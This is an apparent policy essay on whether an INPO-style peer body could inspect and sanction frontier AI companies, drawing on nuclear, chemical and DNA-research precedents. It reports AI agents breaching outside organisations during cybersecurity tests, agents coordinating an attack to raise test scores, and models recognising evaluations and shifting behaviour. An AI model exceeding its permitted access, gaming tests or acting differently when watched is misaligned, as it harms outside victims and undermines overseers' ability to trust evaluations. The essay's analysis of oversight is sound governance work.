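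L may also be smaller for AI companies than it was for the utilities. A household angry about Three Mile Island could not change its electricity supplier, so it had to complain to politicians, who could act against every plant. A company angry with one AI developer can often switch to a rival, which then gains. The government may also decide that AI is too important to the economy and national security to let the industry shrink. Trout points out that a government that rescues an industry is less likely to cripple it with new rules.

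### What chemical accidents cost other companies

The best measurements of shared fate come from the American chemical industry. Barnett and King searched newspapers for fires, leaks and explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, and found 92 usable accidents that had injured or killed someone. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. Using a sample of 735 companies, they examined how each accident affected the share prices of companies that were not at fault. They predicted how each company's share price would move with the stock market, based on roughly the previous year's prices, and compared the prediction with the actual movement in the five days after the accident.

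| Period | Typical loss in share value for another company in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–84) | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985–89) | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began (1990–2000) | Negligible |

A company worth $5 billion loses $55 million if its value falls by 1.1 per cent because of another company's accident. The companies that had the accidents lost about 1 per cent on average over the whole period, so in the late 1980s a rival seems to have suffered about as much as a typical company that had an accident.

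These figures are less solid than the size of the study suggests. Only about 4 per cent of the observations come from before Bhopal, so the first row depends on a few accidents. When hundreds of share prices react to the same explosion, their movements are also far from independent. Barnett and King checked for signs that people were simply forgetting Bhopal and found none, but other things changed at about the same time. In 1989, for example, the public gained access to figures on the toxic emissions of individual plants.

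*Stock Market Reactions to Industrial Disasters*, a student paper by Fan, complicates the last row. It covers 58 explosions at American chemical plants between 1990 and 2017, nearly all of which must have happened after Responsible Care was under way. Competitors still lost a significant amount on average. After minor accidents, however, they gained more from a rival's trouble than they lost from the damage to the industry's reputation. Responsible Care may therefore have weakened shared fate without removing it, at least for serious explosions.

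### How a code can weaken the reason for care

Barnett and King also examined how the programme protected companies. An accident at a member's plant did less harm to other companies, but members were no safer than non-members from the effects of other companies' accidents. The most likely explanation is that members had become better at dealing with the public. They gave thousands of plant tours, talked to local officials and helped one another respond to emergencies. One city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said that the old fears had gone, even though accidents would still happen.

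This was good for shareholders, but King and Lenox found that members were not cutting their pollution any faster than other companies. In the Tuck School of Business's *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King calls the programme a financial success and worries that such schemes will gain "undue credence" with regulators and the public.

This means that a code that reassures the public without inspecting companies could make cheating more attractive, because it weakens the shared fate that is supposed to keep companies honest. In the first section's example, a company gained $500 million by breaking a rule and expected to lose $200 million from the added risk of a disaster, so it came out $300 million ahead. Suppose the industry now adopts such a code, and the public blames the other companies only half as much for a disaster. If that halves what each company would lose, the expected loss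 from a breach falls to $100 million, and the company comes out $400 million ahead.

Responsible Care had no compulsory outside audits in the years that Barnett and King studied, so outsiders had little evidence for telling careful companies from careless ones. If they had been able to tell them apart, a careless company would have borne more of the blame for its accidents itself.

When companies suffer for each other's accidents, they can have a reason to hide the truth. Trout recounts that the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer after the accident, and the case began to reveal damning details about how both companies had operated. They settled abruptly, under pressure from the owners of other nuclear plants. An AI company that learned of a rival's near miss might press the rival to fix the problem, or might prefer that nobody heard about it.

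### Why shared liability did not produce INPO

The utilities had a legal reason to care about one another's accidents before 1979. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets out who pays when a nuclear accident harms the public. In 1975 Congress added a requirement that operators across the country contribute if the damage exceeds the private insurance of the plant at fault. Reddy, writing on a personal blog, argues that this gave every operator a strong incentive to monitor the others. Trout draws the opposite lesson, because the operators created no effective self-regulatory body until after Three Mile Island. Trout emphasises that operators would have to pay only after an accident.

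The size of the charge probably mattered as well. In the 1970s an operator owed at most $5 million per reactor for each accident, and the claims from Three Mile Island never grew large enough to trigger the charge. Even if the chance of an accident that did trigger it had been 1 in 100 every year, the expected cost would have been only $50,000 a year per reactor. INPO's budget in 2010 came to almost $1 million per reactor, or roughly $300,000 in 1979 prices. No utility would have paid for INPO just to reduce that liability. The utilities were frightened of losing their plants, a loss the liability law did not cover.

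Making AI companies pay for one another's accidents also does nothing by itself to stop a careless company. Suppose an AI disaster does $100 billion of damage to the public, the company at fault can pay only $20 billion, and the law divides the other $80 billion among its four rivals. A breach that adds 1 percentage point to the risk of disaster then costs each rival an expected $200 million, which gives them good reason to want it stopped. But the company that commits the breach still loses only $20 billion in a disaster, as it would without the law, so its rivals need some way to inspect and punish it.

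A mutual insurer for AI, of the kind Trout proposes, could provide both. Companies would pay annual premiums in advance against a remote danger, and the mutual could inspect them and charge careless ones more, much as NEIL does using INPO's findings. The companies would also elect the mutual's board, which would give each of them some say over the others' behaviour. Trout would make this insurance compulsory, partly so that the companies could cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law. However, Trout estimates that commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion, so most of the damage in this example would need another source of money.

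### Did rivals lose or gain in 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had used a message board to coordinate the attack because they were trying to score better on a cybersecurity test.

A rival with a clean record might have profited from this. But by the end of the month, Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). *OpenAI escaped and hacked just days ago* (Sellers, 2026) presented the incidents to insurers as a single problem of AI breaking out and breaking in. Observers were right to see a common problem, but this is not evidence that one company suffered for another's accident,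 because Anthropic had accidents of its own to explain.

Business customers do not seem to have punished OpenAI for the Hugging Face breach. Ramp, which handles payments for American companies, tracks which AI developers its clients pay. In May Anthropic led this market with 41 per cent to OpenAI's 39 per cent, according to *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (Begeek, 2026). *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported that OpenAI was gaining ground in data published in August, after the breach. Begeek attributes such switching to performance, price and restrictions on data. However, the August figures can reflect only the first few weeks after the breach, and a large company may take much longer to change supplier over safety concerns.

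Businesses did not turn away from the AI industry as a whole either. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September, after a steady rise since late 2022.

Their spending is harder to interpret because prices were falling. It grew by only 1.5 per cent across August and September, according to *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (SnipVote, 2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch story. The summary attributes the slow growth to price cuts of roughly half at OpenAI and Anthropic, and says that the volume of use kept climbing. *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) also found that cheaper models were pushing spending down. In October spending rose another 1.65 per cent to a new peak, according to *New Fronts in the AI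 Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). A loss of confidence after the July breaches may have reduced sales, but any reduction was too small to distinguish from the effect of falling prices.

Researchers can't use share prices to answer this question. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic traded on a stock exchange in August, so nobody could repeat Barnett and King's study on them. Google's parent company and Microsoft are publicly traded, but AI models are only part of what they sell, and too many other things move their shares in any given week to isolate the effect of another company's accident.

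The political effects look more widely shared among AI companies. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a public health website earlier in the year. He called OpenAI's months-long delay in disclosing the breach unacceptable and raised it with Sam Altman in New York, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI ‘agent’ hacked Australian public health service website* (2026). That criticism was aimed at one company, but the government also launched an urgent review, and Sandle (2026), in *Australia’s Medicare AI incident exposes growing challenge of controlling autonomous agents*, treated the breach as a problem with autonomous agents in general.

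Meta and Nvidia, which had no part in the July breaches, were among the six companies that signed the September commitments in the United States. This may be the best example of companies giving something up because of a rival's accident, but they gave up very little. The pressure came partly from inside the industry. Mills reports that the Hugging Face incident and those that followed led top AI executives to call for slower development and stronger regulation.

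One consequence may even have helped OpenAI's rivals. After further incidents came to light in September, OpenAI paused training on its most capable models until it was confident of better safeguards. A competitor that kept training could have used that time to catch up, although nobody has shown that any did.

This is weak evidence of how a real disaster would affect AI companies. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, but Mills's sources said most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. If AI resembles the chemical industry in Fan's study, minor incidents at one company will tend to help its competitors and serious ones will hurt them. Customers' calm in 2026 therefore does not refute Trout or Bhardwaj, who worry about much larger accidents.

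It does suggest that AI companies have so far lost little business even from their own incidents. They would have to base any estimate of L on a disaster that none of them has experienced. The utilities were in a similar position in 1978. They had already had a near-miss at Davis-Besse, and a law already made them share the cost of an accident, but they founded INPO only after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

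## Could a peer body inspect AI companies, punish members and reach outsiders?

Fear of a rival's disaster only weakly restrains AI companies for now, so a self-regulatory body would have to catch and punish members that broke its rules. In the first section's inequality, q is the chance of being caught and S is the sanction.

INPO's inspectors have an advantage over anyone inspecting an AI company. A reactor changes little for decades, its crew works from written procedures, and engineers can list most of the ways it might fail. INPO could leave two years between visits. An AI company keeps changing its models, the software around them and the tasks it gives them. An auditor's conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

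### What an inspector would need to see

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look inside a company's models, learn how it trains them and how it divides its computing power between projects, read its records of safety decisions and interview its staff. Several of them work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, so they have something to gain from more auditing. But it is hard to see how an inspector could do the job with much less. The inspector would need access to at least four things:

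- Models before release, so that dangerous abilities show up in a test before they show up in public.
- Models that the company uses internally, which can do harm without ever reaching a customer. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were trying to score well on a test.
- Training plans, which would give inspectors time to prepare for a new model and might reveal that the company was rewarding the wrong behaviour.
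- Security, because someone who steals a model is not bound by any rule that its owner has accepted.

AI companies allow far less than this. In December 2025 most outside evaluators could only put questions to a model and read its answers, as an ordinary user can. A few, usually those working for governments, got earlier or deeper access. Almost no outsiders examined a company's safety culture or the controls around its models. Companies negotiated each arrangement in private and had considerable influence over the timing and scope of the work and what the evaluators published. Little had changed by July 2026, when Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote in their Council on Foreign Relations article that companies still granted access at their own discretion, one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements.

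Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, which Fortune (2026) describes as some outside testing with limited access. At the second, which they recommend soon for the leading developers, auditors would examine the whole company and rely less on its own statements. Nobody yet knows how to carry out the third and fourth, and only a fourth-level audit could rule out that the company was deceiving the auditor about something important. The lack of such an audit is a serious gap for a body with real penalties, because heavier penalties give a company more reason to hide things.

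Anthropic discloses more than most AI companies. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models and describes how the company monitors its own use of them, but Anthropic wrote the report itself.

Anthropic's experience with METR, the model-testing organisation, suggests that preparing for an outside review can lead a company to find problems it had missed. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found the three incidents, mentioned in the previous section, in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff came across a batch that the search had missed, and this led them to a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts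 and found nothing else as serious.

The size of that search is also unlike anything in a plant visit. A first, automatic pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. Reading one a minute, full-time, a person would need about 77 years and an INPO team of 20 would need nearly four. Anthropic had Claude read them instead. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that developers now typically use one AI agent to watch another. A peer body would therefore need its own AI reviewers or have to trust those of the company it was inspecting.

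### Measuring a system that may recognise the test

Even with full access, inspectors need an agreed way of judging what they find, and Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think that no settled science of testing frontier models exists. New models soon reach top marks on the standard tests, which then can't be used to compare them. Testers often don't report how uncertain their results are. Two competent auditors could examine the same model and disagree on whether it complied with a rule, and a company facing a large fine would dispute the finding. At Peach Bottom, managers' objections to four or five of INPO's 431 findings took over a meeting.

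A more recent difficulty is that the model may realise it is being tested. On 2 December 2026 AISI published results from its testing of new models. In 96 per cent of runs of one test before its release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. In the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

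INPO had a human version of this problem in the night crew at Peach Bottom.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real tasks but in only 0.1 per cent of tasks where it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of the inspectors' runs, they will see misbehaviour in about 0.14 per cent of them. They would see one or two cases in a thousand runs, compared with ten in a thousand real tasks.

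The 96 per cent doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. A model can wonder whether it is in a test and then do what it would have done anyway, which is what Anthropic asks of Claude. Anthropic has a more direct measure of whether awareness affects behaviour. Its researchers use tools that read a model's internal activity, and a second model judges whether a sense of being tested shaped a substantive choice. It judged that this had happened in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, another recent model. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no idea of how the choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that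 awareness of testing may be more common than the company believes.

Inspectors could rely less on staged tests and more on records of ordinary work, where a model has fewer cues that it is being tested. The General Electric engineers on shift at Peach Bottom similarly saw what INPO's visiting teams had missed. Inspectors would need permanent access to a company's logs, and where those logs record what customers asked, constant checking would intrude on customers' privacy. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems once they are in use, raises this problem.

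Tests can also cause the accidents they are meant to prevent. In August AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access so they would have the tools of a real attacker. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and was not ready to resume most of its testing until around the start of October, after tightening internet controls and starting to monitor tests as they ran, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by a single outside partner. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet, but a configuration error had left it connected. A body that accredited testers would have to inspect those testers almost as carefully as it inspected the companies.

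### Keeping secrets from rivals' staff

An AI company's most valuable secret may be short enough to remember. An inspector who learned that a competitor had found a cheaper way to train models could explain the idea to colleagues at their own company without copying a file. Training plans are nearly as sensitive, because a competitor could learn from them when to expect the next model and how much computing power the company had committed to it.

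The utilities had few secrets of this kind, so they lent staff freely. Ho Nieh, who now chairs the NRC, was on loan to INPO from a utility, Southern Nuclear, when President Trump nominated him to the commission in 2025, according to the trade magazine Nuclear News. INPO now faces a problem like the AI companies', because new reactor companies have designs to protect from one another. Jeff Place, the INPO executive whom Gallier interviewed, said INPO was drawing up non-disclosure agreements with some of them just to be able to talk to them.

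Loaned staff could still help an AI body inspect areas where a company gains little from outperforming its competitors. They might check how the company handles incidents, or whether employees can raise a concern without damaging their careers. They could also test finished models, since a rival can learn a lot about how a model behaves without seeing how its developer built it. OpenAI and Anthropic have already assessed the safety of each other's systems, which Brundage and colleagues count among the promising early examples.

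Outside auditors are a better choice than peer inspectors for reviewing training plans and internal records. Companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, possible buyers and the specialists they hire to break into their networks. Brundage and colleagues would let only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could summarise documents that the company was unwilling to hand over. The auditor would publish a shortened report and give the full one to the company's board. Using an auditor might also ease antitrust concerns, since rivals would not be exchanging their plans directly.

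The people who know how to test frontier models increasingly work for the companies that build them, so auditors would often have to be recruited from those companies. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend cooling-off periods for people who move from AI companies to auditors or back. That is sensible for auditors, but it would rule out INPO's arrangement, in which borrowed staff return directly to their employers and take better methods with them. Auditors with several clients could also spread good methods, though they would have to avoid revealing one client's confidential methods to another.

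A confidentiality agreement that protects a training method can also hide a bad result. One compromise would be to keep the evidence secret and publish the grade. INPO publishes neither, but it shows each company's grades to the chief executives of all the others.

Six American companies have promised to hire auditors by 31 December. The access those auditors get will be an early sign of how much companies are willing to grant. If the auditors see only finished models, they will add little to what evaluators could already do.

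### What a private body could take away

A company can leave a self-regulatory body rather than pay a fine, so the body's power to punish has to depend on something members cannot easily do without. The table lists the main candidates.

| Sanction | What exists for AI in December 2026 | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Outsiders publish scores and report incidents, but no peer body grades companies | INPO's grades, shown to all the chief executives |
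| Loss of certification | No industry-wide safety certificate to lose | Accreditation of nuclear training, which an NRC rule backs |
| Insurance | Some cover is on sale, but some insurers exclude AI harms altogether | NEIL, which insures only utilities that belong to INPO |
| Customers' contracts | Buyers can ask for an audit, but have no common requirement | NIH's research grants |
| Access to computing | Cloud companies could cut off a customer, but have no known agreement to do so for a peer body | The NRC's power to shut a reactor |

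Publicity is the only sanction that a new body could use on its first day. INPO's experience suggests that it works when it embarrasses somebody with authority over the executives. Peach Bottom's executives put up with bad grades for more than two years, and left only after Pate had gone to the directors who could dismiss them. Directors at some AI companies lack that power. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so its directors could hardly remove him over a poor safety grade. Customers haven't shown much interest in safety so far either, judging by how little business OpenAI seems to have lost after the Hugging Face breach.

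A certificate would be more effective if losing it harmed the company. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines seven American schemes for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It then sketches an industry-run version for AI, in which an outside auditor would check each developer and a public register would list those that passed. The industry body could demand corrections, suspend or withdraw a certificate, and publicly name developers that fell short.

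Mitch and colleagues rate this scheme below government rules on both security and likely compliance. Developers would join mainly because staying out looked bad, and the body would be tempted to keep its standards lenient to avoid deterring them. But Mitch and colleagues think the scheme would burden the industry less. Companies may also follow rules more sincerely when they helped write them, and their technical knowledge can make the rules more practical. The study is about protecting models from theft and misuse, but the same reasoning applies to other safety rules.

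Insurance gave INPO much of its power over its members, but no AI company's insurance depends on belonging to a peer body. Insurers find AI's dangers hard to price because these are new, poorly understood and possibly catastrophic. Brundage and colleagues think audits could supply the missing information, and they want governments to buy AI only from companies with explicit cover for AI risks. That would give insurers a reason to ask for audits and companies a reason to pass them. A developer can go without cover until a government or a large group of customers insists on it.

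The DNA rules drew much of their force from NIH's grants. AI companies have no single funder like that, but their customers could have a similar effect if many of them required the same certificate. In the first section's example, a body that caught half of all breaches needed a penalty of at least $600 million. If customers that require the certificate bring a company $1.2 billion in profit a year, a six-month suspension would cost it $600 million, which is just enough. If inspectors caught only one breach in ten, the suspension would have to last two and a half years. By then the customers would have found another supplier, and the company would have little reason to seek the certificate again.

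The federal government could start this off through its purchasing. Mitch and colleagues describe a scheme in which only authorised developers could sell to federal agencies, and those that broke the rules would lose their authorisation. The scheme would reach only companies that wanted the government's business, and strict rules would deter some of them. But it would make a certificate valuable immediately, without a new law, which is more than the voluntary bodies can offer at present.

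Cutting off a company's access to computing would come closest to the NRC's power to shut a reactor. A developer that rents its computers cannot train or run a large model without them. Ansari cites proposals for cloud companies to check their customers' identities, record their activity and enforce rules on them. He examined 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI systems in use, and found that 15 could build on technology that major providers already run commercially. But that finding assumes that the company running the model cooperates. None of the 20 is adequate against a capable government that runs the model itself.

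The commercial obstacles may be just as serious. Google owns its data centres, so nobody could cut it off in this way. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the biggest sellers of computing and also develop models, so a careless developer may well be renting its computing from a rival. If they refused service to a competitor at the request of an industry body, the competitor would probably sue. Of the three, only Google signed the September agreement. Nvidia, which sells the chips that most developers depend on, also signed, but the published terms do not commit it to withholding them from anyone.

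In nuclear power and DNA research, a single organization controlled each strong sanction. One regulator licensed reactors, one mutual insured nearly all of them, and one agency funded most of the biology research. AI has competing insurers, cloud providers and customers, and a company that loses one can look for another. A private body would have to persuade several of these competitors to act together, and some might break the agreement.

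### Reactor companies that stayed out of INPO

INPO's membership is less settled than it was when every nuclear company was a utility. Dozens of organisations, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, now want to build new kinds of reactor in the United States. In April 2026 E&E News reported that several were balking at joining INPO. Nine companies were taking part in a Department of Energy pilot programme for advanced reactors, which had a presidential goal of starting nuclear reactions by 4 July. Only one of them, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

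Of the other eight companies, Oklo, which Sam Altman backs, hoped to join the supplier programme as early as this year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said membership was possible but made no commitment. Two companies replied without saying whether they planned to join, and two did not reply.

Aalo's adviser, Jimmy Glotfelty, gave the fullest reasons. INPO designed its methods for large plants, and it is not obvious how they should apply to very small reactors. The company also wanted to know how the NRC would oversee such reactors before committing to a second set of rules. Until then, it would keep using good practices from INPO and other sources. Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work for the NRC, said that these businesses want to make money and question anything that does not directly help them do so. Newcomers have not seen what INPO did for the older plants, so they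 are more likely to regard it as red tape.

Most newcomers had only designs, with no control room to inspect or crew to grade, so it was reasonable for them to wait to join INPO, provided that they joined before they began to operate. Still, using INPO's methods without paying for INPO looks like free-riding, and newcomers would also benefit from the reputation that the utilities have built over more than 40 years.

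Place answered with the argument that had persuaded the utilities in 1979, that an accident at any plant would hurt all of them. He also argued that companies save money by having fewer emergency shutdowns, since getting a plant running again after even a simple one costs about $10 million. INPO invited newcomers onto a committee that advises it on how to adapt. By April it had 11 reactor suppliers in its programme, had signed non-disclosure agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with another five. Place said that these included most of the leading companies in the new market. He was less sure what INPO would do about the pilot reactors, which the Department of Energy authorises instead of the NRC.

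On 21 July TerraPower announced that INPO had accepted it as an operating member, the status that utilities hold. It was the first advanced reactor company to join on those terms (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). Its chief executive, Chris Levesque, said that membership reflected the company's commitment to the safety and performance that INPO had championed (TerraPower, *CEO Statement*, 2026).

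TerraPower's circumstances probably explain its interest in INPO as much as its principles do. It has an NRC permit for a 345-megawatt plant in Wyoming, began building in April and plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028. A company on that licensing route must satisfy the NRC's rule on training, which utilities meet through INPO's accreditation. Insurers use INPO's practices to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Companies in the pilot programme do not yet face the same pressures. One company is not much evidence, but INPO seems to attract newcomers most easily when they will later need a regulator's approval and insurance.

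The NRC officials who favour lighter inspections point to the existing plants' good record, but E&E News found that some of the start-ups have a different safety culture. If the agency eases its oversight of plants in general because INPO's members are careful, it will also be relying on companies that INPO has never visited.

### AI developers outside the American agreements

An AI body would start with far more outsiders than INPO has. Only six companies signed the September agreement, and the Standards Authority's founders did not expect their first assessments to cover Meta or many open-source developers. The companies that did not sign include France's Mistral and China's Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, all of which release models for anyone to download.

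Some of their reasons for staying out would resemble Aalo's. A small developer would have to pay for audits designed around much larger companies before it knew what its own government would require. But INPO has a long record, and the utilities that run it are mostly potential customers of the reactor companies that join. Mistral, by contrast, would have to follow rules written by its strongest competitors, and a Chinese company would have to let an American body examine technology that both governments regard as important to national security.

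Nuclear power shows that American inspectors can work in China. INPO's staff visit an advanced reactor at Shidao Bay several times a year through the Atlanta centre of WANO, the operators' international association, and they helped the plant move from construction to operation. WANO is also setting up a centre in Shanghai. But the Chinese plant does not compete with American utilities for customers, and the visitors examine how people run it. Politics also affects WANO, and several utilities moved from its Moscow centre to its Paris one because of the war in Ukraine.

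Downloadable models are hard to control even when their developer wants to cooperate. INPO can ask a member to stop running a reactor, but a company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Ansari notes that users can remove the safeguards inside such a model by training it further. A cloud company that hosts the model can still apply its own controls, but these don't reach someone who runs it on a private computer. An inspector would therefore have to reach the developer before release, when a developer outside the peer body has no obligation to allow an inspection.

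A peer body could put some pressure on outsiders through their customers. If large American companies, their insurers and cloud providers all asked for the same certificate, a Chinese or French developer that wanted their business would have a reason to get it. The certificate would matter much less to a developer that gave its model away or sold mainly at home.

Governments can reach further than a peer body. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. The law covers foreign companies that put their models on the European market. Fortune reports that some people think the Act and its code of practice in effect require independent auditors.

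However, a developer can stay below a threshold of this kind by building on an existing model or by letting a smaller model spend longer on each answer. Ansari suggests that some abilities that would take 10²⁶ calculations of training in a model that answers at once might take only a hundredth as many in one that works through a problem at length. A peer body that used such a threshold to decide who should belong could miss companies as capable as its members. Hassabis's plan to define the frontier by test scores would avoid this if somebody could test the outsiders' models.

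### Whether a body of leaders could hold its members

Outsiders add to the danger that members face, but this alone does not make cheating more attractive. In the first section's example, three careless outsiders would raise the chance of a disaster by 3 percentage points and cost each member an expected $600 million. A member would bear that loss whether or not it kept the rule, so it would still gain $300 million by breaking it, as before.

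Competition from outsiders makes breaches harder to deter. Suppose following the rule delays members' products or makes them more expensive, and each member loses $200 million of business to outsiders as a result. A member that breaks the rule now gains $700 million instead of $500 million. To deter it, a body that catches half of all breaches needs a penalty of $1 billion, up from $600 million.

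The members would still be better off with the rule than without it. If all five broke it, each would gain $700 million but take on an expected loss of $1 billion, leaving it $300 million worse off. If outsiders took more than $500 million from each member, however, the members would be better off without the rule, even if it were perfectly enforced.

So a body of leaders could probably hold its members to rules that burden them little, or that customers reward. Protecting models from theft is an obvious candidate, since each company already wants to do it. Rules that noticeably worsen or delay a product would be much harder to sustain. Brundage and colleagues raise the same concern about audits. Audits always cost something, so if only some companies take part, the responsible ones are at a disadvantage and the public remains exposed to the least careful.

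The body could relax its standards to attract outsiders, a temptation that Mitch and colleagues describe. The 1990s chemical code shows the risk, since it admitted companies without checking them and then had no sanctions to threaten them with. A strict body with few members would at least give customers accurate information about those members.

How well a peer body protected everyone else would depend on how far ahead its members were. If members reach a dangerous ability first, their rules apply when it is newest and least understood, and they have a few months to find and share defences. Amodei puts the lead over China at 6 to 12 months at most. After that, an outsider may release a model with the same ability for anyone to download. Brundage and colleagues count any system within a year of the best as part of the frontier. By that definition, an American peer body has no way to inspect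 some of the companies that most need inspection.

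## Can rules about safe practice be turned into limits on speed?

A peer body could most easily enforce rules that barely delay its members' products. Several AI executives now want rules whose whole purpose is delay, and the precedents give less reason to think it could enforce those.

### What each group gave up

| Precedent | What members agreed to do | What they remained free to do |
|---|---|---|
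| INPO | Run their plants to a high standard and accept inspection | Generate as much electricity as they could sell |
| Responsible Care | Follow more than 100 management practices | Make and sell as many chemicals as they liked |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Put off two types of experiment, for what turned out to be seven months | Continue all other recombinant work |

INPO sometimes persuaded a company to keep a plant shut until it was fit to run, but it never asked the industry to generate less power. Responsible Care did not set a numerical target for pollution. Only the biologists stopped work, and only on a short list of experiments that they expected to discuss again within months.

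INPO's record is therefore good evidence that companies can hold one another to demanding standards of work, but hardly any evidence that they can get one another to slow down.

### Why care paid the utilities

Careful operation made the utilities money, because a plant that seldom breaks down generates power for more hours and needs fewer costly restarts. So for many of INPO's rules, the gain from breaking them (G) was probably small or even negative.

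Utilities could also help one another with little risk to their own business, because most of them sold power at regulated prices in separate territories. A company in Georgia could lend its best operators to one in Pennsylvania without losing customers. The companies stayed in INPO after many states opened their electricity markets, but nobody was asking them to run their reactors less. A cap on operating hours would have given them a much stronger reason to leave.

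AI companies sell to many of the same customers, and a company that waits may never catch up. This could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. If a better model helps its owner build the next one sooner, a small lead could keep growing.

The length of software task that AI systems can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, according to METR figures that Felstead cites. At that rate, a rival that kept working through a six-week pause would end it with a model that could handle tasks about 27 per cent longer, a noticeable but hardly decisive advantage. After a year's pause, the rival's model could handle tasks eight times as long.

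### The opening example with a larger prize

Suppose the rule in the first section's example is now a pause, and breaking it wins a lead worth $5 billion instead of $500 million. The company's expected loss from a disaster is still $200 million, so the expected sanction must reach $4.8 billion to deter a breach. If the body catches half of all breaches, the penalty has to be $9.6 billion, about 170 times the $57 million that FINRA fined Robinhood. Shared fate alone would deter a breach only if a disaster cost each company $500 billion.

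Unlike the savings from skipping a test in the earlier example, the lead cannot go to all five companies at once. If all five break the pause and move at the same speed, none of them gains the $5 billion, and each has an expected loss of $1 billion from the higher risk of disaster. A pause that held would therefore be worth more to them than the original safety rule, even though each company would be much more tempted to break it.

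Companies that deal with each other for years can sometimes keep an agreement without a formal penalty, because a company that cheats has to face its rivals' response. Suppose cheating earns a company $5 billion but ends the agreement, and the renewed race costs it $1 billion a year. If the company expects to face the same rivals for ten more years, the race would cost it $10 billion, more than it gained by cheating, so it should keep the agreement. If it expects the race to end in two years, the race would cost it only $2 billion, so it should cheat. It also knows that its rivals can make the same calculation, which gives it a reason to cheat first.

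The utilities could expect to run reactors alongside each other for decades. An AI company that thinks one company could gain a decisive lead doesn't expect to coexist with its rivals in this way, and that belief can weaken its commitment to shared restraint even if it is wrong.

### Tests that hold up the work

The best argument that rules about safe practice can limit speed is that they can bar a company from continuing until its model passes a test. Work then slows exactly when safety research has fallen behind, and nobody has to agree on a speed.

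The biologists' experience suggests that safety rules can limit speed. They had to wait for weakened bacteria before they could clone mammal genes, and the wait lasted longer than the moratorium had. Scientists who might have rejected a two-year pause accepted this safety condition, even though it took about two years to meet.

Alaga and Schuett (2023) designed a scheme of this kind for AI in *Coordinated Pausing*. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and similar models. The other developers would be told and would stop work on comparable models too. They would all resume once the danger was understood and they had met agreed safety thresholds.

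If every developer has to stop when one fails a test, the one that failed has much less to gain from carrying on, because no competitor can use the delay to get ahead. But this also gives every developer a reason to prefer easy tests. Reporting a worrying result would halt a company's own work and anger its competitors, so someone other than the developers would have to run the tests.

The timing of the test also matters. If a model fails a test before release, the company can keep using it internally to build the next one, and the race would continue out of public view. To slow development, the test has to come before further training or before the company uses the model for AI research.

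Anthropic's new waiting period does apply at that point. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and Amodei said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If a company would otherwise take 90 days to get from one model to the next, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 16 per cent. If AI systems shortened the cycle to ten days, the same wait would more than double it. The rule therefore slows development only slightly today, but would have a much larger effect in the situation Amodei fears most.

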